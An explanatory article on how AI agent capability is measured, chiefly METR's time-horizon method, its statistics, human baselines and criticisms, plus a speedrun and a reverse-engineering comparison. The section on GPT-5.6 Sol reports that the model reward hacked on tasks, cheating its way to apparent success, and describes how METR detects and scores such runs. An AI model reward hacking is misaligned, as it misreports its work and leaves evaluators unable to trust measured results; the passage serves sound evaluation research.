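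This check doesn't rule out reuse of ideas from the wider research literature. People reuse ideas too, and borrowed techniques produced most of the speedup in the contest's early months. But METR estimates that people need about two hours for each 1% speedup from a borrowed idea, and about eight times as long for an original one. An agent that mainly borrows therefore looks efficient compared with people who have to invent, although a person could have borrowed the same idea quickly.

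### Records that build on earlier records

Each record changes the task for the next entrant. If an earlier agent has found the easy improvements, a new agent starting from there will have a shorter measured horizon, even if it is just as capable. METR's starting code contained some improvements made by agents, including Station's, so METR's horizon estimates may be slightly too short.

METR found no upward trend in the time people needed for each further 1% improvement as the record fell from three minutes to about one and a half. The contributors it interviewed said that good ideas had become scarcer but their tools and intuition had improved. A constant price of $2,500 was therefore a reasonable local estimate for early 2026.

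That regularity no longer holds. No improvement in the period METR studied exceeded about 8%. Later in the year, one record cut the time by 40.9%, to 39.9 seconds, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports a further cut of 83.2%, to 6.7 seconds. Brunborg used the machine's mostly idle processors to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training text, and gave the model the most common of those tokens as hints.

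A cut of that size equals about 178 successive improvements of 1%. At $2,500 each, they would cost around $440,000, more than METR's estimate for all human work on the contest up to April 2026. The constant price therefore doesn't apply to rare, large advances. An agent that found one would have an enormous horizon, but another run of the same agent might find nothing. An evaluator would need many runs to estimate the typical result.

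### Whether the gains carry over to large models

Frontier models are much larger than the speedrun's model, and a trick that saves a second of training on the small one may not help them at all. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared the contest to culturing common bacteria at a hobbyist level and thought it unlikely to help leading companies much. Prime Intellect also says it is not strongly convinced that methods from such a speedrun would work at scale.

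The speedrun can produce methods that are useful elsewhere. The main example is Muon, an optimizer that a human contributor invented for the third record. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted it. METR uses Muon as its example of a breakthrough, whereas the speedrun's maintainer described the changes METR's agents made as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

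Brunborg's hints may also lose value at larger scale. They help because a small model can't memorise passages it has seen only a few times in a short training run. A frontier model trains for much longer on far more text, so it may already have learned much of the information in the table.

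## METR's time horizon, which uses human working time instead of rank

METR's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR calculates it from results on about 230 tasks.

Unlike a percentile, a horizon can keep rising after an agent beats everyone in a reference group. METR's tasks take people anywhere from one second to about 30 hours, so one scale can cover the weak models of 2019 and much stronger recent ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) cite the Lexile Framework for reading as a precedent in education because it also ties a measure of ability to an outside scale. They contrast the horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many more benchmarks but is harder to interpret.

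### What a 12-hour horizon means

Suppose three engineers finish a task in 6, 12 and 24 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of their times, the cube root of 6 × 12 × 24, and rates the task at 12 hours. If a fourth engineer gives up, the rating stays the same, because METR averages only the successful attempts.

An agent with a 12-hour horizon has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human 12 hours. This doesn't mean that it beats half of all engineers, because its rank depends on how many of them can finish the task, which the horizon doesn't measure. The same agent would be less reliable than nearly all engineers on a task that nearly all of them can finish, but more reliable than most on a task that most give up on.

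Human time serves only as a measure of how hard a task is, so a 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and need to look up less. METR limits each run by time and by the amount of text the model may produce, but unlike in RE-Bench, it doesn't try to match the human hours.

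These times come from skilled professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average but start each task with little background knowledge. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

A task must also be a single piece of work. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

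The "50%" is also easy to misread as the chance of success on each task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the task set used at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who ran it repeatedly and could recognise a correct answer would therefore have solved only about two thirds of these tasks.

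Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If runs were independent and success depended only on the model and task length, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Repeated runs on one task therefore add much less information than runs on new tasks.

### The tasks and the runs

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a task set with 228 tasks. It has 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from HCAST, a collection of longer tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five from RE-Bench. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, with one to 20 tasks in each. METR added 73 tasks to the previous version's 170 and removed 15, which raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR has timed people on only some of the tasks and estimates the times for the rest.

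Before a full test, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes obvious technical failures. It then starts six independent runs per task, though many of its published results use eight. Each run counts as a pass or a fail, even on RE-Bench tasks, where the underlying score is continuous. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 24,008 runs in the public data for the 228 tasks.

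The software that manages the runs can also affect the result. When METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks under both. The horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes for o3 and rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this is random variation between runs, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria.

### The logistic curve

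METR fits a curve to each model's results. For a task that takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length t at which p is 50%, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−β). If β = 0.6, this factor is about 0.66, so the odds fall by about a third.

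Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the exponent is 1.67 and (1/4)^1.67 is about 0.099, which makes the 80% horizon about 1.2 hours. The full curve for this agent looks like this:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
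| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 5 days of 24 hours | 20% |

The agent would fail one in eleven 15-minute tasks but still complete two in five 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is more useful to anyone who needs reliable work, and for this agent it is a tenth of the 50% horizon. The formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

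To find h and β, METR chooses the values that make the observed results most likely. It maximises

Σ w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over tasks, S is the share of runs that passed and p is the predicted chance. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

The logarithms heavily penalise a curve that gives a low probability to what actually happened. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the predicted chance of failing a one-minute task is 1.9%, and a failure adds 4.0 to the penalty. With a steeper curve, β = 1, the predicted chance is 0.14% and the same failure adds 6.6. Occasional failures on trivial tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and tends to raise the 50% horizon.

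This can lower a model's 50% horizon even when its results improve. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. When METR altered the results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

Until March 2026, METR's code mistakenly penalized large values of β in the fit, which had a similar flattening effect. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

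METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

The data don't require a logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of maths and programming puzzles, calls the curve a convenient form that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning breaks down. It also fits a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time, and gets similar horizons and nearly the same ranking of models. The choice of curve matters more for the 80% horizon. On an exponential curve, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon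 of 3.9 hours, instead of 1.2 hours on the logistic curve.

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. To estimate this uncertainty, METR draws random samples of task families, tasks and runs from its data, refits the curve each time, and takes the range that contains 95% of the results. This range often runs from half the estimate to double it.

### The latest horizons and the doubling time

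METR's January 2026 estimates for some well-known models, from before the March correction, were:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

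The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap almost entirely, so these figures alone can't show which of the two is better.

The tasks soon became too easy for new models. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task set. None of the 228 tasks takes more than 30 hours, and the best models fail few of them. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires tasks that it often fails. Without them, the estimate depends on a few results and the assumed shape of the curve.

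METR published its next update on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". By then, METR had added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Across the older and newer task sets, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

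A work week is much longer than 16 hours, so this estimate must depend mainly on the new long tasks. It is also for a 50% chance of success. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon were 40 hours and its β were 0.6, its 80% horizon would be about four hours. The same update found that models still do worse than people on tasks that call for judgement instead of a checkable answer.

Small differences in doubling time have large effects over a year:

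| Models and task set | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, both sets combined | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, old set | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, version 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, old set | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, version 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The horizon clearly grew faster after 2023 than before, but the rate depends on the tasks. Moving to version 1.1 lowered METR's estimate for one GPT-4 model by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the growth between them look steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that the two sets also share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated sets.

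The doubling time is still more trustworthy than any single horizon. If METR overestimated every task length by the same factor c, each horizon h would be c times too long. Because ln(c × h) = ln c + ln h, the trend line on a logarithmic chart would move up but keep the same slope, so the doubling time would not change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis under several assumptions about errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, while the horizons were less stable. An error factor that grew with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope.

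The growth surprised even Cotra, who works at METR and described the surprise in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, or about a work week. Cotra had already set this forecast above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours.

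### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian found that the first rise is much easier for AI than the second.

METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, called a spline, that can never fall but may rise quickly in some places and slowly in others. The simpler of their two models is

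ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where α is the ability of the AI model and f converts human time into difficulty. All 26 models share the same f. Their fuller version also estimates the difficulty of each task separately, allows for similarities within task families, and treats repeated runs as related.

The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. So a task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, only slightly harder for an AI model than one that takes 3 minutes.

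In the simpler model, the 50% horizon is the time t at which f(log₂ t) = α / β. Where f rises slowly, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Suppose f rises by 1 per doubling of human time in most places, but by only 0.25 per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes. An improvement that doubles the horizon elsewhere would multiply it by 2⁴, or 16, in that range, taking a model from 2 minutes to about 30.

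To check that the spline wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era AI models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

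The finding therefore matters mostly for the early part of METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian find very little difference, at any task length, between a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon, although METR's chart shows that rise as almost two doublings. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, and their results don't shorten the latest horizons.

*BRIDGE* (2026) found that difficulty rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time across several benchmarks, and used the relationship to estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed. This is compatible with the previous result, because a line can fit well over a range from seconds to days and still be wrong in one part of it. Nguyen and Fithian also found a strong overall relationship, and when they put their own estimates of ability on METR's scale, the results were almost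 identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart seems to be a good measure of general ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

No one knows whether the line continues beyond METR's current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate on longer tasks. If week-long tasks turned out to be no harder than day-long ones, a modest improvement could raise a model's time horizon from one day to one week.

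### GPT-5.6 Sol and reward hacking

METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, depends heavily on how METR scores cheating. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours with reward hacking counted as failure and more than 270 hours with it counted as success.

METR normally uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for reward hacking. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them. A run in which the model cheated gets a zero.

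Suppose an agent makes ten runs on a long task. It solves the task honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. METR could also drop the cheating runs, which would give 50% (three of six). But that assumes the agent would have done as well in those runs as in the others, and it may cheat mainly when it is stuck.

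*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* notes that models may sometimes cheat on tasks they could have solved properly, so scoring cheating as zero can also be too harsh. The 11.3 hours may therefore understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do when it doesn't cheat. The lower figure is still a much better description than the higher one of how often the model did the work it was given.

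A 24-fold difference in horizon doesn't require a 24-fold difference in success. If both curves had β = 0.6, they would give these results:

| Human time for the task | Success with an 11.3-hour horizon | Success with a 270-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 55% | 89% |
| 30 hours | 36% | 79% |

On the second curve, the model still passes 79% of tasks at the upper limit of METR's range. Its success rate would not drop to 50% until tasks were nine times as long as the longest in the set. The 270-hour figure is therefore an extrapolation, and it shows little more than that the model could pass most tasks when it was allowed to cheat.

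Even a careful review leaves some uncertainty. In this example, if reviewers missed a quarter of the cheating, the measured success rate on eight-hour tasks would rise from 55% to about 64%. A curve with the same slope through that point would give a horizon of about 20 hours, almost twice the correct figure.

### The main criticisms and METR's answers

Much of the criticism concerns the small number of tasks at each length. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed almost 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. Its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it passed none of the six tasks between two and four hours long, which were mostly cybersecurity puzzles. A company could raise its model's horizon considerably by training it on a few such puzzles, without making it better at other work.

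METR agrees that the choice of tasks has a very large effect, and points to its wide intervals. Enlarging the task set partly addresses the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate rose only from 56 to 60 minutes, so the odd results between two and four hours had probably not distorted it much. The interval for Opus 4.5 also narrowed, with its upper limit falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR can't rule out that a company has trained a model on similar tasks, and a general measure of software ability should not depend on a few puzzles.

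*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals are too wide to be useful. A reply to the post says that the incomplete human baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench already took several researcher-years, and that baselines for longer tasks would take far more. This explains the shortage of tasks, but the estimates remain imprecise. Comparing results task by task is often a better way to tell whether one new model outperforms another.

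Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 post, that several growth curves fit the data about equally well and that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. METR answers the first point by saying that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. That test doesn't cover later models. The doubling time has since fallen from about seven months to between three and four, so a single exponential no longer describes the whole period well, and it is unclear from the data whether growth will speed up further.

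The dispute about 80% horizons comes from two meanings of "80% success". It can mean an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or an 80% average success rate across all tasks of that length. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy for a model, which passes them 98% of the time, and the other half are hard, and it passes those 50% of the time. Its average success rate is 74%, but it would pass a task midway between the two groups on the logistic scale about 88% of the time. One hour is therefore within the model's 80% horizon under the first meaning but not the second.

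Moss believes that METR calculates something close to the first. A METR researcher replied that its method is closer to the second, because the fit uses results from all tasks, including the unusually hard ones. Nguyen and Fithian's work supports the reply. Their fuller model explicitly averages over easy and hard tasks, and for the strongest AI models it gives almost the same curve as a plain logistic fit. A tenfold error therefore seems unlikely for these AI models, though METR's own tests suggest that a twofold error is quite possible.

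The most important practical criticism is that the horizon is a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with data OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. For September 2026, Naam puts the leading 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures are about 12 and 9 minutes.

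These ratios exaggerate the disagreement with METR. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. The comparison also pits the best model available against the models the two companies had data on. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which is still a very large gap.

METR has never presented the horizon as a measure of whole jobs. It says an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't do eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work, because that work involves other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian mention two studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly, one by METR on understanding videos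 and the other on a broad range of tasks from the labour market.

Naam's objection therefore applies more strongly to forecasters who read the chart as a timetable for automating research than to METR's own description of it. But the same models' results differ by a factor of 30 or 40 between the two settings, which is much more than the statistical errors in METR's estimates. A company needs data from its own work to know how long a task it can safely hand to an agent.

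## How strong the human baselines are

A time horizon depends on the people METR timed as much as on the agent, because slower baseliners make every task look longer. Weak baseliners also improve an agent's rank when an evaluator compares agents with humans directly.

### Who METR's baseliners were

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the human baseliners for METR's original task set. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the HCAST tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents, without AI tools, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. METR paid bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

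The human baseliners often failed. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes on tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, but they give the number of attempts as 558 in one place and about 460 in another, so the success rate was between 51% and 62%. METR's own staff attempted the very short tasks and had a success rate of 95%, partly because METR had dropped tasks that more than one person failed. The longest tasks often had success rates below 50%.

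Many of the failures seem to have had little to do with how hard the task was. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme made this worse, because someone who was stuck could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or giving up, then moving on to another task.

Applying METR's method to the human baseliners gives them a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The same paper gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because of the pay scheme, and the comparison does not show that o3 was a better engineer than these people in 2025.

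The baseliners were also newcomers to every task, which matters a great deal in real software projects. To measure this, METR gave outside contractors and several AI models some issues from one of its own code repositories. The people who maintained the repository had already fixed them:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
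| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

A score of 1 means the maintainers could accept the work as it was, and 0.25 means it still needed minor changes. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. On issue 11, which involved writing simple comments in ten files, no model fully succeeded in about 30 runs, although a maintainer needed only five minutes.

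Those ratios probably don't hold everywhere, since METR designed its benchmark tasks to need little background knowledge and the test covered only a handful of issues. If they did, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. The horizon is still likely to be too optimistic for a manager who wants to know whether an agent can replace an hour of work by someone who knows the code.

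Kwa and colleagues believe, however, that their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the task times shorter than an average engineer's.

METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task with long instructions can therefore get a longer time rating than an equally hard task with short ones. This may be one reason why Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a weak predictor of difficulty for AI on tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, though they did not test this explanation.

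### Noise in the task times

Equally qualified people can take very different amounts of time on the same task. METR measured this variation on tasks that several people had completed, and estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within about three times the task's true length, meaning the typical time for people like the baseliners.

When nobody has completed a task, METR uses its researchers' estimate of how long it would take a human. It also checked such estimates against human times that it collected later, and about 80% were within a factor of four.

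METR models both kinds of error as lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.78 for one attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. With n successful attempts, METR takes the geometric mean, and the standard deviation falls to 0.78 / √n. The range that contains 80% of the results is then:

| Source of the task's length | 80% of results are within a factor of |
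|---|---|
| A researcher's estimate | 3.8 |
| One successful attempt | 2.7 |
| Two successful attempts | 2.0 |
| Four successful attempts | 1.6 |

A task rated at eight hours from one attempt could easily have a true length of three hours or 22. One attempt is better than an estimate, but the improvement is small for a whole day of a skilled person's work.

Human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. In its January task set, METR (2026) measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the other 26. Cotra gives this as one reason not to take the newest models' time horizons literally.

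Noise also introduces a bias, because the tasks with the longest ratings are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated. Suppose 40 tasks actually take five hours and five take 20. If METR rates a quarter of the five-hour tasks at 20 hours and gets the rest right, ten of the 15 tasks rated at 20 hours are five-hour tasks. An agent that passes those ten will seem able to do 20-hour work.

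METR tried two corrections. When it capped all task lengths at eight hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%. The other correction, called SIMEX, adds more random noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. For example, if doubling the variance of the noise raised a horizon by 43%, removing the noise should lower it by about 30%, since 1/1.43 is about 0.70.

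METR estimates a reduction of about 30% for the best models, but it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The same correction would raise 80% horizons by roughly 20%, with a similarly wide range. METR has to extrapolate because it can add noise to its data but can't remove any.

METR's usual confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. Moss's reanalysis of the same data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, does the same, and Moss warns that its intervals are too narrow as a result. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertain human times widens the intervals by 14%.

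That is a modest change because errors on separate tasks partly cancel out, which an error shared by all tasks would not do. If all the baseliners were slower or faster than the intended population by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value of a 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about five to 28 hours.

### Counting the failed attempts

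METR leaves failed attempts out of its task times, partly because a failure caused by boredom or missing expertise is weak evidence of how hard the task is for an AI model. It would also need many more attempts to estimate how people's chance of success on each task grows with time.

However, a failed attempt contains some information about how long a task takes. Suppose three people finish a task in two, three and four hours, and a fourth gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours. The fourth person would have needed more than eight hours, so the geometric mean for all four is at least (2 × 3 × 4 × 8)^(1/4), or 3.7 hours, which is 29% longer. If the fourth person had given up after ten minutes, METR could learn almost nothing from the attempt.

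ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. Doubling times again moved by less than 10%.

This adjustment is about as large as METR's correction for noise, but in the opposite direction. A 30% reduction followed by a 28–47% increase would leave a horizon between 10% lower and 3% higher. The two may not cancel this closely, because the analyses used different methods and both are uncertain. Still, METR's published horizons are not obviously too high or too low for the kind of people it timed.

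The doubling time could still be biased if stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler raises this possibility and has asked METR for the data needed to check it. If the people on long tasks were twice as fast as those on short ones, a true rise in the horizon from one hour to 16 would be measured as a rise from one hour to eight. METR would count three doublings instead of four, and progress would be faster than its chart shows.

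### Comparing the agent's success curve with the human one

On long tasks, METR's baseliners often succeeded less than half the time. Some critics of the fixed 50% standard have proposed a human-relative horizon instead, which is the task length at which the agent's success rate falls below the baseliners'.

Both are METR's usual logistic curves, written so that the logarithm of the odds of success on a task of d minutes is a − b × log₂ d. The height of a curve depends on a and its slope on b. The two curves cross where

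log₂ d = (a_agent − a_human) / (b_agent − b_human)

The baseliners have a = 2.55 and b = 0.39, and GPT-5 has a = 4.1 and b = 0.58. The right-hand side is 1.55 / 0.19, or 8.2, which puts the crossing at a little under five hours, or about four and a half hours with unrounded values. GPT-5 was therefore more reliable than the baseliners on tasks shorter than that, even though its 50% horizon was 2.3 hours at the time.

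For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation puts the crossing at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The model's curve falls almost exactly as fast as the human one, with b at about 0.40 for the model and just under 0.39 for people. The formula divides by the near-zero difference between the two slopes and uses the result as an exponent, so a tiny change in either slope would move the crossing by a factor of thousands.

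The human curve gives the baseliners a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task. If people with better incentives would succeed 50% of the time, and the human curve otherwise keeps the same starting height, Opus 4.5's crossing falls to 35.9 minutes. The following success rates, calculated from the fitted curves, show why:

| Human time for the task | METR's baseliners | Claude Opus 4.5 | Hypothetical stronger baseliners |
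|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 71% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 53% | 63% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 33% | 50% |

Opus 4.5 is 11 to 15 percentage points ahead of METR's baseliners at every task length in the table, so the two curves don't meet at any realistic length. With the same results, the model is only slightly ahead of the hypothetical group on 15-minute tasks and is behind it on one-hour tasks.

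Even the ranking of the AI models depends on which human group they are compared with. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, has a crossing of 440 minutes against METR's baseliners, far below Opus 4.5's. Against the stronger group, its crossing is 39.4 minutes, slightly above Opus 4.5's.

The stronger group is invented, so 35.9 minutes is no better an estimate of Opus 4.5's ability than 444 billion. The calculation mainly shows how little we can learn from METR's data about how often motivated people succeed at long tasks. A 22% success rate at 16 hours is a poor guide to what engineers can do, because METR paid for at most eight hours and people could often earn more by giving up. METR's own measure never required an accurate human success rate.

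The proposal does address a weakness of fixed success rates. If good engineers with enough time complete only 60% of some kind of task, an agent that completes 50% is nearly as reliable as they are, but 50% would be poor on tasks that they all complete. To use the crossing point, an evaluator would need baseliners with a reason to keep trying, and enough attempts on long tasks to estimate the slope of the human curve accurately. Reporting the two success rates side by side, as in the table, would also be safer because, unlike the crossing point, they don't jump when the slopes are similar.

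### Choosing the experts in a reverse engineering study

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, October 2026) compared agents with people at software reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. It reused the results of 48 people from an earlier study, who ranged from novices to experts. Nine AI models attempted the same two programs five times each. Neither the people nor the models could run the programs.

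One program, called RPC, uses a custom communication protocol, and the other, Secrets, manages encrypted files. Participants wrote up their findings, and each write-up earned up to seven points, one for each important fact about the program. GPT-5.1 graded the write-ups, and it agreed with human annotators on 94.5% of 200 sampled decisions about the agents' work.

Doria and colleagues used the ten best people on each program as their human reference group. They ranked people by points divided by time taken, because the earlier study had found that this measure separated experts from novices. They then compared the agents with these ten people on points alone.

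Doria and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any shortfall in the agents' scores is smaller than a set margin. They chose a margin of one point because even strong human analysts sometimes missed one fact. With few participants, an ordinary significance test can easily fail to detect a real difference, so a non-significant result wouldn't show that agents are as good as people.

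Let D be the agents' average score minus the people's. The test calculates a lower confidence limit for D, which the true difference exceeds with 95% confidence. If the limit is above −1, the agents count as non-inferior. For the group of three models that the study classes as frontier models, the results were:

| Program | Frontier agents | Top ten people | D | Lower limit | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
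| RPC | 5.20 | 6.70 | −1.50 | −2.21 | No |
| Secrets | 5.07 | 5.50 | −0.43 | −0.92 | Yes |

The result for Secrets is close. If one of the ten people had scored one point higher, the human average would have been 5.6. With the same variation, the lower limit would have been about −1.02, and the agents would have failed the test.

Changing the human reference group has a much larger effect. The scores that Doria and colleagues report for the other 38 people allow the same comparison with different groups:

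| Human reference group | RPC: people | RPC: agents' lead | Secrets: people | Secrets: agents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 6.7 | −1.5 | 5.5 | −0.4 |
| Middle 28 | 4.2 | +1.0 | 3.3 | +1.8 |
| Bottom ten | 1.7 | +3.5 | 0.7 | +4.4 |
| All 48 | 4.2 | +1.0 | 3.2 | +1.9 |

An evaluator who compared the agents with all 48 people could report that agents were clearly better than human reverse engineers on both programs, but the agents are behind the top ten people on both. The agents, programs and grading are the same throughout the table.

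The top ten people were chosen by points per hour rather than by final score. Someone who earns five points in 40 minutes (7.5 an hour) therefore ranks above someone who earns all seven in 70 minutes (6 an hour). The ten people with the highest final scores might be a different group, and their average score would be at least as high. On Secrets, where the chosen ten averaged only 5.5 out of seven, using the highest scorers instead could have reversed the verdict.

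The top ten also look better than they are, because Doria and colleagues selected them by their results on the same program used for the comparison. The group therefore includes some people who were lucky that day, and as a whole it would probably score somewhat lower on a new program. Selecting the group on one program and testing it on the other would have avoided this.

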